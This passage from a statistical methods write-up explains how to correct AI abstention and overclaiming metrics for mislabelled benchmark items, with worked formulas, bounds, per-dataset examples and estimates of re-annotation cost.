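Some studies report how often a model overclaims, meaning that it draws a definite conclusion from insufficient information. If every response is either a definite conclusion or an abstention, the overclaiming rate is one minus abstention recall, so the same correction applies. In the example, the model draws definite conclusions on 40 of every 100 items labelled insufficient. About 20 of the 100 really have sufficient information, and the model answers about 93% of those, or roughly 19. The other 21 or so conclusions are on the 80 items that really are insufficient, so the true overclaiming rate is about 27%, not 40%.

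If O is the observed overclaiming rate and C is the share of definite conclusions on items labelled sufficient, the formula is:

true overclaiming rate = (σO − (1 − ρ)C) / (ρ + σ − 1)

Here it gives (0.38 − 0.18)/0.75, which is again 27%.

The formula works only if O is calculated as a share of the items labelled insufficient. *DEMM-Bench* (2026), which tests whether records of an AI agent's actions contain enough evidence for oversight, divides overclaims by all 64 of its cases. One simple check overclaimed on 48 cases, so its published rate is 75%. Only 56 cases were labelled insufficient, so the rate to use in the formula is 48/56, or 86%.

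### Bounds without assumptions about the model

Researchers who don't have a model's responses to the adjudicated items can still work out the range of possible values for its recall. In the example of 1,000 items, the model abstained on 300 of the 500 items labelled unanswerable, and 400 of those 500 really are unanswerable. If it abstained on all 100 mislabelled items, it abstained on only 200 of the 400, and if it abstained on none of them, it abstained on 300. It may also have abstained on any number of the 25 unanswerable items labelled answerable. Its true recall is therefore between 200/425 (47%) and 325/425 (76%).

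If the model abstains at least as often on correctly labelled "unanswerable" items as on mislabelled ones, the lower bound rises to 56%. These bounds need no annotation beyond the estimates of ρ and σ, but testing the model on more items won't narrow them.

*Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) uses this approach for a COVID-19 antigen test that missed 15.4% of the infections found by PCR. Suppose PCR itself misses 10% of infections and never gives a false positive. Then the infections that PCR found but the antigen test missed are 13.9% of all infections. The antigen test also missed some or all of the 10% that PCR missed, so it missed at most 23.9% in total. Given the data, the minimum is 20%. These bounds don't assume that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, but they are still narrow enough to be useful and show that the published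 figure was too low.

### Separate error rates for each dataset

A single ρ can be badly wrong for individual datasets. Suppose a benchmark has two datasets of equal size, and ρ is 0.98 in the first and 0.62 in the second. All the "answerable" labels are right, and the model's false abstention rate is 5% on both. If its true recall is 90% on the first dataset and 40% on the second, its observed recall is 88% and 27%. Correcting both with the average ρ of 0.80 gives 109% and 32%.

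Kirichenko and colleagues average their results over datasets, so correcting AbstentionBench's overall score requires error rates for each dataset. Adjudicating 100 items with each of the two labels in all 20 datasets would mean about 4,000 items, or slightly fewer because some datasets are small. Publishing each dataset's uncorrected score takes no extra work and at least lets readers see which results depend on doubtful labels.

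### When the adjudicators may be wrong

Adjudicators can also make mistakes. Choi and colleagues show that the same kind of formula corrects for these if researchers know how often they happen. Suppose the adjudicators recognise every unanswerable item but overlook 30% of the answers that faulty edits left behind. If they uphold 80% of the "unanswerable" labels, then 0.80 = ρ + 0.30(1 − ρ), so the true ρ is 0.71. Corrected recall rises from 73% to 82%. If researchers don't know the adjudicators' error rates, one judgement per item isn't enough to determine ρ. They need repeated judgements or a more reliable check, such as showing the adjudicators passages that others found.

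Some items have no single correct label because annotators apply different but reasonable standards. Researchers can then score the models under each standard. Suppose 60 items are unanswerable under both a strict and a lenient standard of evidence, 15 are unanswerable only under the strict one, and 25 are answerable under both. Model A abstains on 48, 3 and 2 items in these groups, and model B on 45, 12 and 3.

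| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, strict labels | 68% | 76% |
| False abstention rate, strict labels | 8% | 12% |
| Recall, lenient labels | 80% | 75% |
| False abstention rate, lenient labels | 13% | 38% |

Model B has the higher recall under the strict standard and model A under the lenient one, so anyone comparing their recall has to say which standard they used. If the order had been the same under both, nobody would have needed to settle the dispute. Scoring twice takes little extra work if the benchmark includes the original judgements. Otherwise, annotators have to label the disputed items again under each standard.

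Researchers can likewise vary how many judges must agree. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on real scientific requests, reports that at least one of three judges found overclaiming in 54.4% of runs, at least two in 26.9%, and all three in 12.9%.

### The cost of re-annotation

Re-annotation takes the most work. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of research papers, including whether the evidence for each was sufficient. At that rate, about nine and a half minutes per criticism, judging each of the 4,000 sampled items once would take about 630 hours, and judging each three times would take about 1,900. At three minutes per item, one judgement each would take 200 hours and three would take 600. Relabelling all of AbstentionBench's 35,000 items once would take 1,750 hours even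 at the faster rate.

Annotators can save time by concentrating on items whose labels look doubtful, but the results then need weighting. The audit by Li and colleagues flagged 913 of MediQ's 2,807 items, or 32.5%. Suppose annotators recheck 100 flagged and 100 unflagged items, and find 40 wrong labels among the flagged items and 5 among the unflagged. The estimated error rate for the whole dataset is then 0.325 × 40% + 0.675 × 5%, or about 16%. Pooling the two samples without weighting would give 22.5%, which is too high because flagged items make up half the sample but only a third of the dataset.

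Drawing equal samples from groups of very different sizes is also an inefficient way to estimate an overall rate. When Choi and colleagues estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy from 200 human labels, the typical error was 4.6 points with equal samples from each confidence group and 2.5 points with samples in proportion to the groups' sizes. Rechecking all 913 flagged MediQ items would take one annotator between 46 and 145 hours at the two rates above. This could correct many of the labels, but it would miss any errors among the other 1,894 items.
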